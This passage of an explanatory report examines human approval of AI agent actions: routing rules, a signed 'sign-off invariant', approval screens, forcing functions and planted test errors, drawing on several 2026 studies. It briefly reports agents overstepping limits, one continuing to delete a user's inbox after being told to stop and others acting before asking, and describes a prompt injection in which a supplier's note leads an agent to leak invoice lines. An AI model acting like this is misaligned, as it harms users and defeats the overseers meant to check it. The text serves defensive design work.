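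How people sign could matter more than where they sign. *What's in a name?* (Chou, 2015) reports seven studies in which common electronic signatures failed to curb dishonesty the way handwritten ones did. In the University of Virginia's *Professor Chou Studies the Psychological Power of the Signature*, Chou says that signing with a computer-generated PIN had practically no effect on cheating and signing with a birthday had little, while a PIN that people had chosen for its personal meaning tended to reduce it. She thinks a signature works by making signers feel present in what they sign.

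The evidence for this is weaker than seven consistent studies would suggest. The textbook publisher Macmillan reproduces the figures from one of them, in which people who signed electronically reported an average score of 14.97 and people who signed by hand reported 12.89. Only the electronic average is significantly higher than the roughly 13 expected from honest reporting, judging by the figures. But comparing the two groups directly, with only about 30 people in each, gives a p-value of about 0.08, which misses the usual threshold for significance, so the study doesn't settle whether the two kinds of signature differ in their effect.

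Even a firm result on honesty would be weak evidence about approvals. Unlike someone who lies on a tax form, an approver who has stopped reading does not know the truth and usually has no wish to deceive anyone. Thinking about honesty might make her uneasy about signing something she hasn't read, but it would not give her more time or a better screen.

Neither Chou nor Kristal and colleagues measured whether people read what they signed, so their experiments don't show whether a manager who approves with a fingerprint or face check reads more than one who clicks a button. A company could test this directly by randomly assigning approvers to one method or the other, planting the same errors in both sets of requests, and comparing how many of the faulty requests each group refuses. The test should run for several weeks, because people already use the same sensor many times a day to unlock their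 phones, and research on habituation gives good reason to expect that any extra care would fade.

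## Rules that force an action to reach a human signer

There is little evidence that signing makes people read, but a company can decide how many requests it sends them. A finance manager has time to phone a supplier if she gets three requests a day, but not if she gets 300. To limit requests, the company needs a routing rule that determines whether the system runs an action, blocks it or sends it to a person. It also needs a guarantee, called the sign-off invariant, that an action routed to a person cannot take effect without that person's approval.

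### Block, run or ask

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe routing in three steps. The software first blocks any action that matches a list of forbidden actions. It then runs any action that matches a list of harmless ones, and sends the rest to a person.

The order of the checks matters when an action is on both lists. Suppose a company lets its agent pay any invoice below 1,000 euros but forbids payments to accounts that its bank has flagged for fraud. If the software checked the harmless list first, it would pay a 900-euro invoice into a flagged account.

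*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes a program that sits between an agent and its tools. A manager signs a mandate that lists the tools the agent may use, the limits on each and the period of validity. Each permission is marked automatic, confirm or forbid. If a valid permission covers an action, the program lets the action through when the permission is marked automatic and asks a person when it is marked confirm. It refuses all other actions, including those the mandate did not foresee.

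Huang and Zhou's rule therefore sends an unforeseen action to a person, while Racioppi's program refuses it. Asking a person keeps the agent useful but gives the approver more prompts. Refusal avoids those prompts, but someone has to write a new permission before the agent can take on a new kind of work.

Racioppi's formula needs to handle overlapping permissions differently. Suppose one permission automatically allows payments up to 50,000 euros and another requires confirmation for payments to foreign accounts. A payment of 48,000 euros abroad fits both, and the formula, read from top to bottom, allows it without confirmation. The prototype in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* avoids this by applying the most restrictive matching rule.

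Approvers also add to the harmless list when they tell an agent not to ask again. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends tying each such permission to a specific command, set of inputs or resource. For example, a manager might let the agent pay one electricity company up to 400 euros a month. She would then have judged those payments in advance, which she would not have done if she had allowed all payments. Many Claude Code users had given similarly broad permission by allowing whole programming languages.

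### Which actions should reach a person

Huang and Zhou use two criteria to decide which actions go on the lists: whether anyone can undo the action and how much damage it would do if it were wrong. Both matter, because a serious mistake that someone can reverse the same afternoon may end up doing less harm than a minor one that nobody can reverse.

Effects on other people are another reason to ask a person for approval. A mistake in a private draft harms only its owner, but an email to a customer has consequences outside the company, and the sender cannot take it back. Novelty is also a reason to ask, because past experience is a poor guide to an action without precedent. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) lists six reasons an agent may give for asking a person: the action is new, it is irreversible, it is too large, the agent is unsure, the agent lacks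 authority, or a fixed rule requires approval.

Applied to the accounts department, with invented amounts, the criteria might work like this:

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Possible loss | Affects others? | New? | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match an invoice to an order | Yes | A few minutes | No | No | Run |
| Pay a regular supplier €300 | Rarely | €300 | Yes | No | Run, up to a monthly total |
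| Pay €48,000 to a changed account | Rarely | €48,000 | Yes | Yes | Ask |
| Delete all payment records | No | Very large | Yes | Yes | Block |

The monthly total stops an agent from splitting a large payment into small ones. Racioppi's mandates can include such a total.

Totals do not help when different actions, each permitted, add up to a breach. Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, gives the example of an agent that reads customers' personal details and then sends an external email. Errico wants the routing software to track what the user asked for and what the agent has already done. When that history is unclear, the software should hold the action until it has more information.

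History can also make an action look safer. In another of Errico's examples, deleting database records looks dangerous until the software takes into account that the user asked the agent to clean up test data. But this requires interpreting the user's words, and Anthropic's automated check also made mistakes at that step.

AWS warns against leaving the classification to a language model that reads the same untrusted material as the agent, because a fraudulent email could cause the model to classify a payment as low-risk. AWS recommends using fixed rules to determine the classification, with the option of adding a model's assessment that the rules recheck. Schrock takes the same precaution with the agent's stated reasons, which the system may show to the approver but may never use to relax a rule.

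Classification goes wrong even without an attacker. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested a language model that sorted tools by their consequences, such as spending or deleting, using only the tools' descriptions. If a user had forbidden a category, the model would have let through 14% of the tools that belonged in it and blocked 4% of those that did not. Sending the model's uncertain cases to a person reduced the share wrongly let through from 14% to 11%, so the model was confident in most of its misses.

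The test set included difficult tools by design, so everyday error rates may be lower. But the model judged each tool as a whole, without the details of a particular request. A payment tool looks the same whether the agent uses it to send five euros or 48,000, so a company also needs rules about amounts and recipients.

### The sign-off invariant

Once the company has decided which actions need a person, it can state the guarantee exactly. Call these actions the guarded class. The system may execute an action *a* of that class at time *t* only if a signed approval record *R* exists for which all of the following hold:

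1. digest in *R* = digest of *a*
2. signer of *R* has authority over *a*
3. signer of *R* ≠ proposer of *a*
4. *t* ≤ expiry time of *R*
5. no execution before *t* has used *R*

It is called an invariant because it must always hold for every action in the class. Schrock's draft contains very similar conditions. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Schrock, of the company EMILIA Protocol, submitted it individually, and its status page shows no IETF endorsement.

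Requiring a record stops an agent from acting first and asking later, as models sometimes did in Rupawalla's simulated bank. The words "only if" make a valid record necessary, but the system does not have to act when it has one. In Schrock's design, the executing system checks its current rules again and can still refuse, for example because the bank has frozen the account since the manager approved.

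The matching digest prevents the agent from switching the account after the manager approves. A later section covers how the system computes and signs the digest.

Without the condition on authority, an agent could collect a genuine signature from an employee who has no say over payments. Schrock therefore requires the executing system to determine itself who may approve, rather than accept a list supplied with the request. The record also identifies the version of the company's policy that applied. If the company lowers the manager's limit from 50,000 to 40,000 euros at noon, her morning approval of 48,000 no longer counts. A deputy can approve only what both the deputy's own permission and the manager's authority cover.

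The third condition is separation of duties, the rule that whoever proposes an action may not also approve it. It stops an agent from approving its own payment and an employee from inventing a supplier and then paying it. Under Schrock's definition, the proposer is typically the agent, so a manager could tell the agent to pay a friend's company and then approve the payment without breaking the rule, even though the manager made both decisions. To prevent this, a company has to count the person who set the task as a proposer too.

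An expiry time limits how much can change between approval and action. Schrock's example record is valid for 15 minutes, so if the supplier phones after five minutes to say that it never changed its account, the approval remains valid for another ten. Haryanto, in *Intent-Governed Loops for Accountable Agentic AI*, proposes a stricter rule under which an action becomes invalid as soon as any evidence behind it changes. Haryanto's architecture is an untested concept, and it can react only to changes that reach the system. A short expiry can also rush the approver, who may not manage to reach the supplier within 15 minutes and may approve anyway. The period should therefore start only after she has had time to investigate.

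Making each approval single-use prevents the agent from paying twice with it. A double payment can happen by accident, for example if the connection fails after the bank has sent the money and the agent tries again. The system has to check that the approval is unused and mark it as used in one indivisible step. Otherwise two copies of the request could arrive together and both pass the check.

Even then, the protection covers only systems that share one list of used approvals. Schrock still promised single use "globally" in the July 2026 draft, but had narrowed the promise to such systems by August. If the company pays through two banks with separate lists, the same approval could work once at each.

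### Requiring two approvers

For the largest payments, many companies want two approvals. Schrock's draft covers this with a rule that a set number of eligible people, such as two out of five, must each sign. The signers must be different people, none of them the proposer, and one signature alone authorizes nothing. All signatures must also belong to the same attempt. Otherwise an agent could make the same request twice, get one approval each time, and present the two as a pair.

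The benefit of a second approver depends on whether the two people miss the same things. If each independently catches 60% of bad requests, together they catch 84%. If each catches only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, together they catch about 25%. In practice the gain is likely to be smaller, because both see the same screen and a good forgery may fool them both. A better arrangement gives them different information, for example by having one telephone the supplier while the other checks that the goods arrived.

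Schrock acknowledges that the rule does not stop two people from conspiring, one person from controlling two registered identities, or a manager from forcing an employee to sign. But it leaves a signed record of who approved the action, which may deter some of these abuses.

### Enforcing the rule outside the agent

Instructing an agent to ask for approval does not force it to do so. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* describes an AI safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and continued when she told it to stop.

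The check therefore belongs in a part of the system that the agent cannot change or avoid. In Racioppi's design, all the agent's requests pass through a separate program, and the tools accept connections only from that program. The program doesn't use a language model to make its decision, so a cleverly worded email cannot get it to make an exception. Racioppi is still building the system and has published no test results.

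Where the check takes place determines who can get around it. Schrock distinguishes three arrangements:

| Who checks the approval | In the payment example | Who can avoid the check |
|---|---|---|
| The system that carries out the action | The bank refuses a payment without a valid approval | Only someone who controls the bank's system |
| A program between the agent and that system | The company's payment software checks before contacting the bank | Anyone who can change the company's software |
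| Nobody, before the action | The company files the approval for auditors | The agent |

The last arrangement can produce the same approval records as the first, so an auditor who sees a valid signature also needs to know whether the payment would have failed without it. Schrock requires each record to show which arrangement applies, although the draft's own reference software did not yet include this.

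A system that refuses by default blocks an action when something it needs is missing or broken. Racioppi's program refuses if a mandate has expired, if it cannot verify a signature, or if its list of withdrawn mandates is too old. AWS recommends that if no reviewer answers in time, the system should pass the request to another reviewer or fall back to a safe option, usually blocking the action. If silence counted as consent, a fraudster could get an action approved by sending the request when reviewers are away, such as on a public holiday.

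If an action can't proceed without approval, an unanswered prompt can delay wages or an urgent repair. A company that hasn't named a substitute approver will be tempted to turn the check off the first time this happens.

EMILIA Protocol's designers also checked its logic with software that searches a simplified mathematical model of the system for a sequence of steps that breaks a rule. Within the model, the software found no way to reuse an approval, approve one's own action or skip the approval step. Schrock reports that in one set of checks the designers deliberately removed the single-use step, and the software found the expected attack, in which someone uses the same approval twice. This is good evidence that the step is needed and that the model can reveal when it is missing.

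These results apply to the model, not to any company's installation of it. Schrock warns that they prove nothing about how an AI model behaves or about a computer that an attacker has taken over. One of the models covers only the case where exactly two people must both sign, so it does not prove the general rule for larger groups.

### What the invariant leaves out

None of the invariant's five conditions requires the signer to have read anything. Schrock acknowledges that a valid record does not prove that the signer understood what they signed. Cigna's doctors could have met all five conditions if they had signed their batches of denials this way.

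The invariant secures two of the six claims that an auditor reads into a sign-off: the first, that the action reached a person with authority before it took effect, and the last, that the system executed what the person approved. It supports the fifth, the signer's identity, only as far as the key belongs to the person named. It does not support the claims that the prompt showed what would happen, that the person understood it, and that she had the time and power to refuse. Approvers can therefore rubber-stamp every action even when the rule is perfectly enforced.

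How many bad actions the approval step stops depends on two shares. Let *r* be the share of bad actions that the routing rule sends to a person, and *h* the share of those that the person refuses. If bad actions that skip the person simply run, then

overall catch rate = *r* × *h*

| Arrangement | *r* | *h* | Overall catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send every action to a person | 1 | 0.136 | 13.6% |
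| Send selected actions to a person | 0.9 | 0.6 | 54% |

The first row uses the catch rate from Anthropic's test. The second row is based on the assumptions that routing misses one bad action in ten and that the approver, with fewer prompts to answer, catches 60% of the bad actions she sees. On these figures, selective routing catches about four times as many bad actions. It would still catch more if the rule found only a quarter of them, since 0.25 × 0.6 is 15%.

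The calculation counts bad actions but not how much harm each one does. If the one in ten that routing misses are the most harmful, routing's advantage shrinks, and it disappears once each missed action does about 31 times as much harm as one that reaches the approver. A routing rule should therefore send large and irreversible actions to a person even when they are probably harmless.

The assumed 60% is the weaker part of the argument, because even early in a session Anthropic's testers caught only about 17%. With *r* at 0.9 and *h* at 0.17, the overall rate is 15.3%, hardly better than sending everything to the signer. Sparing people from repetition is not enough unless they use the time saved for a check that can reveal the fault, such as the phone call to the supplier.

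### An experiment with rules made in advance

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* reports an experiment from August 2026 that partly tests these ideas. Its results cast some doubt on the expectation that fewer prompts lead to better decisions. The analysis covers 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven were overreach, such as buying a 25-dollar lounge pass or reading private messages.

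One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model had selected in advance ten of the 18 actions that needed the participant's approval, including all seven cases of overreach. The rest could run without it. The third group wrote their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

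| | Approved every action | Model review | Own advance rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach that reached the person | 100% | 100% | 81% |
| Overreach refused when it did | 59.6% | 53.9% | 33.2% |
| Overreach blocked in total | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average time spent deciding | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

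The comparison between the first two groups comes closest to a test of routing. The model cut its group's prompts from eighteen to ten and missed no overreach, so *r* was 1 in both groups. But *h* was slightly lower in the model's group, by a margin small enough to be chance. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, in which case showing fewer could not help much. Routing might still help someone who gets hundreds.

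The advance rules did worst, mainly because most of them left the decision to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. Of the 245 cases of overreach in this group, the rules blocked 31 and let 15 run. The other 199 went to participants, who refused only 66. In the formula, *r* × *h* was 0.81 × 0.33, so participants stopped about 27% of the overreach, and the automatic blocks stopped another 13%.

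Broad categories explain part of the preference for "ask". Someone who chose "never" for spending would have blocked the airport ride they had asked the agent to book. But both actions involving private information were overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing people had asked for. Even so, 23 of the 35 chose "ask". They could not know in advance what the agent would try, so keeping the decision open may have seemed cautious.

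This group's high approval rate is harder to explain. They approved 66.8% of the overreach they saw, compared with 40.3% and 46.1% in the other groups, and had the highest rate for each of the seven actions. Selection could be one reason, since people who chose "never" did not see the prompt, which left the more permissive ones to answer it. But for the lounge pass, 31 of the 35 saw the prompt and 19 approved. Even if the other four had all refused, 54% of the group would have approved, compared with 32% of those who approved every action.

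Perhaps people who had written rules felt they had already made the important decision, or assumed that any action their rules let through must be acceptable. The study did not collect their reasons. Participants also approved some actions they had earlier opposed. In 56 cases, a participant had said before the start that the agent should never do something, but had then written an "ask" rule that covered it. Participants approved 24 of the 56 when prompted. Participants in all three groups reported feeling well in control, so a company could not have identified the weakest design by asking users how in control they felt.

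The groups were not entirely comparable. After exclusions, the original random assignment left 34, 44 and only 16 participants. The study then recruited more people for the advance-rules group alone, and they could have differed from the earlier participants. But the extra recruitment did not create the result, because the original 16 blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved everything, a larger gap than the 20 points in the full sample after statistical adjustment.

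The original groups were also uneven in size. If the software was supposed to assign a third of the participants to each design, chance would produce a split this uneven only about once in 600 tries. More people may have given up when they had to write rules first, and those who stayed may have been unusually agreeable.

The difference from the model-review group is also less certain, because it is no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Nobody could lose real money, and some of the overreach was arguably useful. For example, 88% of the group that approved everything let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. People may reasonably accept an offer they did not ask for, so these approval rates overstate how often they made a mistake, but this does not explain the difference between the groups.

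### A human gate or fixed limits

Designers disagree about how often to involve a person. Schrock argues that before an agent takes a consequential action, a named person should approve that exact action. Ordinary access controls check whether the agent may use the payment system, but they don't detect when it uses that access to pay a fraudster. Haryanto similarly wants any action beyond an agent's mandate to stop until a named authority has taken responsibility for it.

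Others would replace most prompts with automated checks and fixed limits. Their best evidence is Anthropic's test, in which the automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than the testers did. Huang and Zhou describe limits that hold even if every check fails, including a closed-off workspace, restricted network access and a maximum budget. They note that Codex CLI, a programming agent, can run without prompts because its workspace limits the damage the agent can do.

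The two camps agree more than they seem to. AWS warns that sending every action to a person leads to rubber-stamping, but it wants stricter approval for financial transactions, deletions and messages to outsiders. Schrock insists on reserving sign-off for rare, high-risk actions and using automatic rules for high-volume ones. The camps still disagree about actions that can do real harm but happen too often for anyone to examine each one.

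For those actions, the choice should depend on whether the person can find out something the software cannot. When a supplier's bank account changes, for example, the manager can telephone the supplier. If she will not have time to call, the prompt adds little.

A fixed limit reduces the loss even if nobody recognises the fraud. Suppose the company pays no more than 5,000 euros in total to any changed account in the first 30 days. If the real supplier complains about the missing money within that time, a fraudster gets at most 5,000 of the 48,000 euros. Without the limit, if the approver catches 13.6% of frauds, the average loss is about 41,500 euros per attempt. She would have to catch about 90% to bring that down to 5,000 euros.

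But the limit also makes every honest supplier with a new account wait for the other 43,000 euros, and some may stop delivering. It doesn't help against harm that happens all at once, such as emailing the entire customer list to a stranger. For payments, the company can combine the two methods by keeping the limit until someone other than the person who set the task has phoned the supplier on a number already on file and signed for the full amount.

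## Showing approvers what will happen and checking that they looked

A routing rule can send the right request to the right person, but that person still has to find any fault in it. Designers try to help by showing approvers better information or by requiring some effort from them before the approval goes through.

### Four screens for the same requests

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, published in November 2026, tests how much the approval screen matters. In one of its scenarios, a user tells an agent to check supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the individual invoice lines into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor and the file name looks ordinary, but the file contains the invoice lines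 the user wanted to withhold.

Eighty volunteers each used one of four screens to answer 12 requests, making 960 decisions in total. Six of each volunteer's requests were harmless and six broke the user's instructions.

| Screen | What it shows | Bad requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
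| Details | Also the exact inputs, such as file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Log | Also the user's instructions and all earlier steps in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequences | The same facts as the log, arranged around the effect of the action | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

The consequence screen quotes the user's restriction, highlights the relevant earlier steps and shows a short statement above the buttons. In the auditor example, the statement is that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows" and would go to the approved auditor. The reviewer still has to decide whether this breaks the restriction.

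People with fuller screens were better at telling good requests from bad ones. Their d′, a measure of that ability, was about 1.8 with the consequence screen, compared with about 1.3 with the plain prompt. They also refused more harmless requests, so they may have become more suspicious too.

Most of the gain came from adding information. The log and the consequence screen contain the same facts and may prevent bad approvals equally well. After statistical adjustment, people with the consequence screen approved 7.9 percentage points fewer bad requests than people with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. They were also about five seconds faster. When the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved seven of 30 bad requests with either screen, so one short statement may not be enough for the most complicated cases.

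Suppose a company receives 1,000 requests a month, 30 of them bad, and its approvers perform as the volunteers did. Replacing the plain prompt with the consequence screen would stop about nine more bad requests. Approvers would also refuse about 57 more harmless ones and spend almost five more hours deciding. The extra refusals and time are well worth accepting for large payments, but not for renaming files. The real gain would probably be smaller, because half of the volunteers' requests were bad and people look harder for faults they expect to find.

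For the 48,000-euro payment, the details screen would show the finance manager the amount and the new account number, neither of which looks wrong. A consequence screen could show her that the account number was added to the supplier's file on Tuesday, that it came from an email, and that the company has no record of anyone confirming it. That would give her a reason to call the supplier before approving the payment.

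### Who writes the statement of consequences

The statement is only as reliable as the software that produces it. In this design, a separate program records what the agent does and ignores the agent's own description. When the agent writes a file, the program treats everything the agent read for that purpose as a possible source of the file's contents. It can then warn that report.csv may contain invoice lines, whatever the agent calls the file.

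In a separate test with 120 violations, the program detected 107, missed seven and found too little evidence to judge the other six. The volunteers saw only correct statements, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have reacted to a wrong one. Automation bias may also lead an approver who has learned to trust the statement to stop checking the steps beneath it.

The same program can also block actions without asking anyone. Two small AI models under attack carried out forbidden actions in 110 of 240 runs without the block and in 13 with it. The number of harmless tasks they completed fell from 214 to 206 out of 240. If a program can recognise most violations itself, there is little point in showing those to a person. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* suggests sending people the cases where the program lacks evidence. But the screen has the least to show in these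 cases, so the approver would need another source of information, such as the supplier.

### A clear screen can reassure people wrongly

Results were less encouraging for the display of requirements and assumptions that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested. Participants were right in 37 of 48 judgements with the display and 35 of 48 with an ordinary log. The detailed figures imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong results with each.

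When they caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the log. When they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the log. These ratings come from only 11 misses per display, but the higher confidence is worrying because a confident reviewer may be less likely to ask a colleague before moving on.

The green ticks in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' display may be part of the reason. The display put a tick beside each requirement the agent reported meeting, even if the report was wrong. The consequence screen avoids this particular problem by relying on recorded actions.

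A prompt also limits how the approver can answer. Some of Grunde-McLaughlin's participants wanted to propose an alternative when the agent asked for permission, instead of only accepting or rejecting. Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether an action can be undone, and letting users refuse either one action or a whole approach. The finance manager could then forbid any payment to the new account until the supplier confirms it, which would also stop the agent from retrying the payment as two smaller ones.

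### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

Better information does not help an approver who ignores it. Some designs therefore use what researchers call a cognitive forcing function, which makes people do part of the thinking before they can go on. In the best-known version, the person gives their own answer before seeing the AI system's. Mitchell and colleagues explain that people agree more often with an AI system's decision if they see it before they have formed their own.

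Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI gave advice and was wrong about the ingredient a quarter of the time. Some participants saw its advice immediately. Others had to answer before seeing the advice, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

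| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced blind agreement, but people with no AI still did much better on the meals the AI got wrong. The designs recovered less than half of the performance lost to bad advice. The overall score hardly changed, so participants apparently also rejected some good advice. The three designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment gives no particular reason to prefer deciding first over a button or a wait.

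A first answer probably helps because people are reluctant to give it up. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence, on a five-point scale, cut the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 42%. This held after controlling for whether the person and the AI were right, so a confident approver may also keep a wrong answer.

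A company can avoid this conflict by never showing the approver the AI's assessment. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues for combining independent judgements by people and AI instead of giving people AI advice. For approvals, the manager and an automated check could each assess the payment separately, and either could stop it. If the company does show the manager advice, recording her answer first lets it work out later how often she gave way to correct advice and how often to incorrect advice, which it can't learn from ordinary approval records.

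Approvers can't easily decide first when the agent has already prepared the action, because the prompt contains the agent's proposal. The system would have to hide part of the proposal, for instance by asking the manager to enter the account she expects to pay before showing her the one the agent chose. That repeats some of the work the agent was supposed to save, and a hurried manager may enter anything to get to the next screen.

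### Enforced delays and typed numbers

A delay is the easiest of these demands to build. It gives people time to think, and in Buçinca's experiment the 30-second wait did about as well as the other forcing designs. But an approver can spend the wait reading email instead of checking the request. At 300 requests a day, a 30-second wait also adds two and a half hours.

Research on searching pictures suggests that slowing people down isn't enough to stop them from missing rare targets. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier attempts to prevent this. An enforced delay did not remove the effect, and neither did tracking people's eyes and showing them which parts of the picture they had not yet looked at. Video recording made people find more targets overall,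 but they still missed a larger share when targets were rare.

Number matching, which comes from login approvals, requires the account owner to type a number shown on the login page into their phone. It guards against an attacker who has a stolen password and triggers prompt after prompt on the owner's phone until the owner taps "approve" to make them stop. An owner who isn't logging in has no number to type, so an absent-minded tap no longer lets the attacker in. To get around this, the attacker has to get the number to the owner, for example by phoning and posing as technical support.

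The method works for logins because the number is on a different screen, in front of whoever is trying to log in. If an approval prompt shows a code and asks the manager to copy it, her typing proves only that she saw the code, not that she read the payment details. A more useful version would hide the last four digits of the new account number and ask her to enter them as the supplier reads them out over the phone. The software would then compare the digits, so she wouldn't have to notice a mismatch herself. But if she copied the digits from the fraudster's invoice, they would match. The check also wouldn't catch a wrong amount or an invoice for goods that never arrived.

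### Planted errors

An organisation can also show its approvers deliberate mistakes to see whether they notice. Airports have done this for years with threat image projection. As security officers examine X-ray images of luggage, the software occasionally adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to a harmless bag. Officers learn immediately whether they were right, and in the United States those whose monthly results fall below a standard must take more training, according to Becker and colleagues. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that officers would otherwise get almost no feedback, because real threats are so rare.

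Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also make people better at finding real ones. Students searched for a letter T among similar shapes, and only one picture in ten contained a T. Adding planted Ts with feedback improved detection of real Ts without a significant rise in false alarms. In a later experiment with 32 students and two possible targets, T and O, detection of real targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6%.

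The improvement depended on what the planted targets looked like. When every planted target was of one kind, people got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking showed that participants looked first at shapes resembling the targets they had seen most often but did not examine more of the picture, which may explain this. The benefit did not come from feedback alone, and Becker and colleagues conclude that planted targets mainly make people expect to find something.

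Police departments can buy a version of this check for reports written by AI. Axon sells Draft One, which turns body camera audio into a draft report for the officer to correct and sign. Stanley (2024) explains in *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* that a department can have the software insert silly sentences at random, such as one about a flying squirrel, so that leaving one in shows the officer did not read the report.

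Few departments seem to want this. Stanley, of the civil liberties organisation ACLU, quotes Axon's chief executive as saying that "most agencies are saying no". Time may be one reason, since careful reading reduces the time that Draft One saves. Colorado departments that use it told Westword (2025) that it saves 30 to 40% of an officer's time. The safeguards against unread reports have also failed. The digital rights group EFF found that a bug had let officers bypass them at least three times. EFF also points out that Draft One does not keep its original drafts, so a department cannot compare them with the signed reports to see what officers corrected.

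An absurd sentence in a draft, such as one about a flying squirrel, is a good test of whether someone read the page but a poor test of whether they checked the facts. At Carnegie Mellon University, experienced officers corrected prewritten reports containing more realistic mistakes. They missed many, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*. These officers had no training in editing AI text and knew it was an exercise. The Federation suspects that Axon's silly sentences may be of limited use because real AI errors look different. Practising on them may make officers better only at spotting silly sentences. The results for the letters T and O support the Federation's suspicion.

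A finance department should therefore plant requests with changed bank accounts, duplicate invoices or slightly wrong amounts. In Becker's first experiment, one picture in six was planted. At that rate, a manager who gets three real requests a day would also get about three planted ones a week. The company can use the results to estimate how often approvers catch each kind of error. If they catch 40 of 50 planted errors of one kind, their true catch rate for that kind is probably between 66% and 90%.

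The company must ensure that a planted request can do no damage if someone approves it. Anthropic did this in its test by changing only the text that testers saw. A live payment system should not work that way, because it would need a screen that can show something other than what the system will execute, and an attacker could exploit that. A complete dummy request that pays into an account the company owns is safer. The system should also reveal the plant as soon as the manager puts the payment on hold, so that she doesn't phone a real supplier about a change that never happened.

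Approvers will try to spot the dummy requests without doing the checks. They may warn each other, or notice that the dummies always arrive on Mondays or involve unfamiliar suppliers. They would then score well on the test without getting any better at catching real fraud. If the company uses the results to punish people, approvers have more reason to look for shortcuts.

### Asking approvers to show that they understand

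A comprehension check tests whether approvers understand the action itself, whereas noticing a planted error shows only that they found one fault. In the talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman proposes that advanced AI systems should have to ask a person before any consequential action, such as making a large transaction or firing someone. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its pros and cons, rather than just click "OK", and the AI might have to teach them the background and then quiz them.

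Schulman calls the idea "deeply flawed in its own ways". He says it would slow everything down, which would create strong pressure to drop it. He worries most that regulators would use such a rule to stop AI systems from doing useful work, and compares this with New York's subway trains, which still have conductors because the conductors' union lobbied for them.

The proposal is also weak when the agent is mistaken. If the agent has accepted a fraudulent email saying that the supplier changed banks, its explanation to the manager will include the same false claim, and she will pass the quiz by repeating it. The questions should therefore come from a source other than the agent. One such question is "Who at the supplier confirmed this account, and on what number did you reach them?", which the agent's summary cannot answer for her. She could still lie by inventing a name, but someone can check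 that, unlike a careless click.

The closest experiment to such a quiz gives the idea modest support. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI system's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some with deliberate errors. One group first answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan. Another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth got no questions.

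People asked about assumptions accepted faulty drafts less often than people asked about changed steps, but neither group differed reliably from people who got no questions. People who answered both sets of questions rated them most helpful but were not significantly better than anyone else at judging the drafts. The wording of a question evidently matters, and approvers' opinions do not reliably show which wording works.

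An adjusted analysis by Ghosh and colleagues makes the result harder to interpret. In the raw figures, people asked about assumptions gave more accurate feedback than those asked no questions, but the adjusted analysis shows the opposite. It also reverses the difference between tasks with and without errors, so it may have counted right answers as wrong. If so, the questions may have helped more than the raw comparison could establish.

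Explaining something aloud is harder to fake than answering multiple-choice questions. For 2027, the theoretical computer science conference STOC requires authors to explain their papers on video. A company could ask the manager to record a 20-second explanation of why she believes the new account belongs to the supplier. An approver who has never looked at the payment would have little to say, although an AI system could write her a script. Someone also has to listen to at least a random sample of the recordings, or people will soon learn that any recording will be accepted.

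### Why three experiments found such different catch rates

Three experiments have now measured how often people refuse an agent's bad requests, and the results range from 13.6% to 75.8%.

| | Anthropic's test | Approving every action in a simulated day | Four approval screens |
|---|---|---|---|
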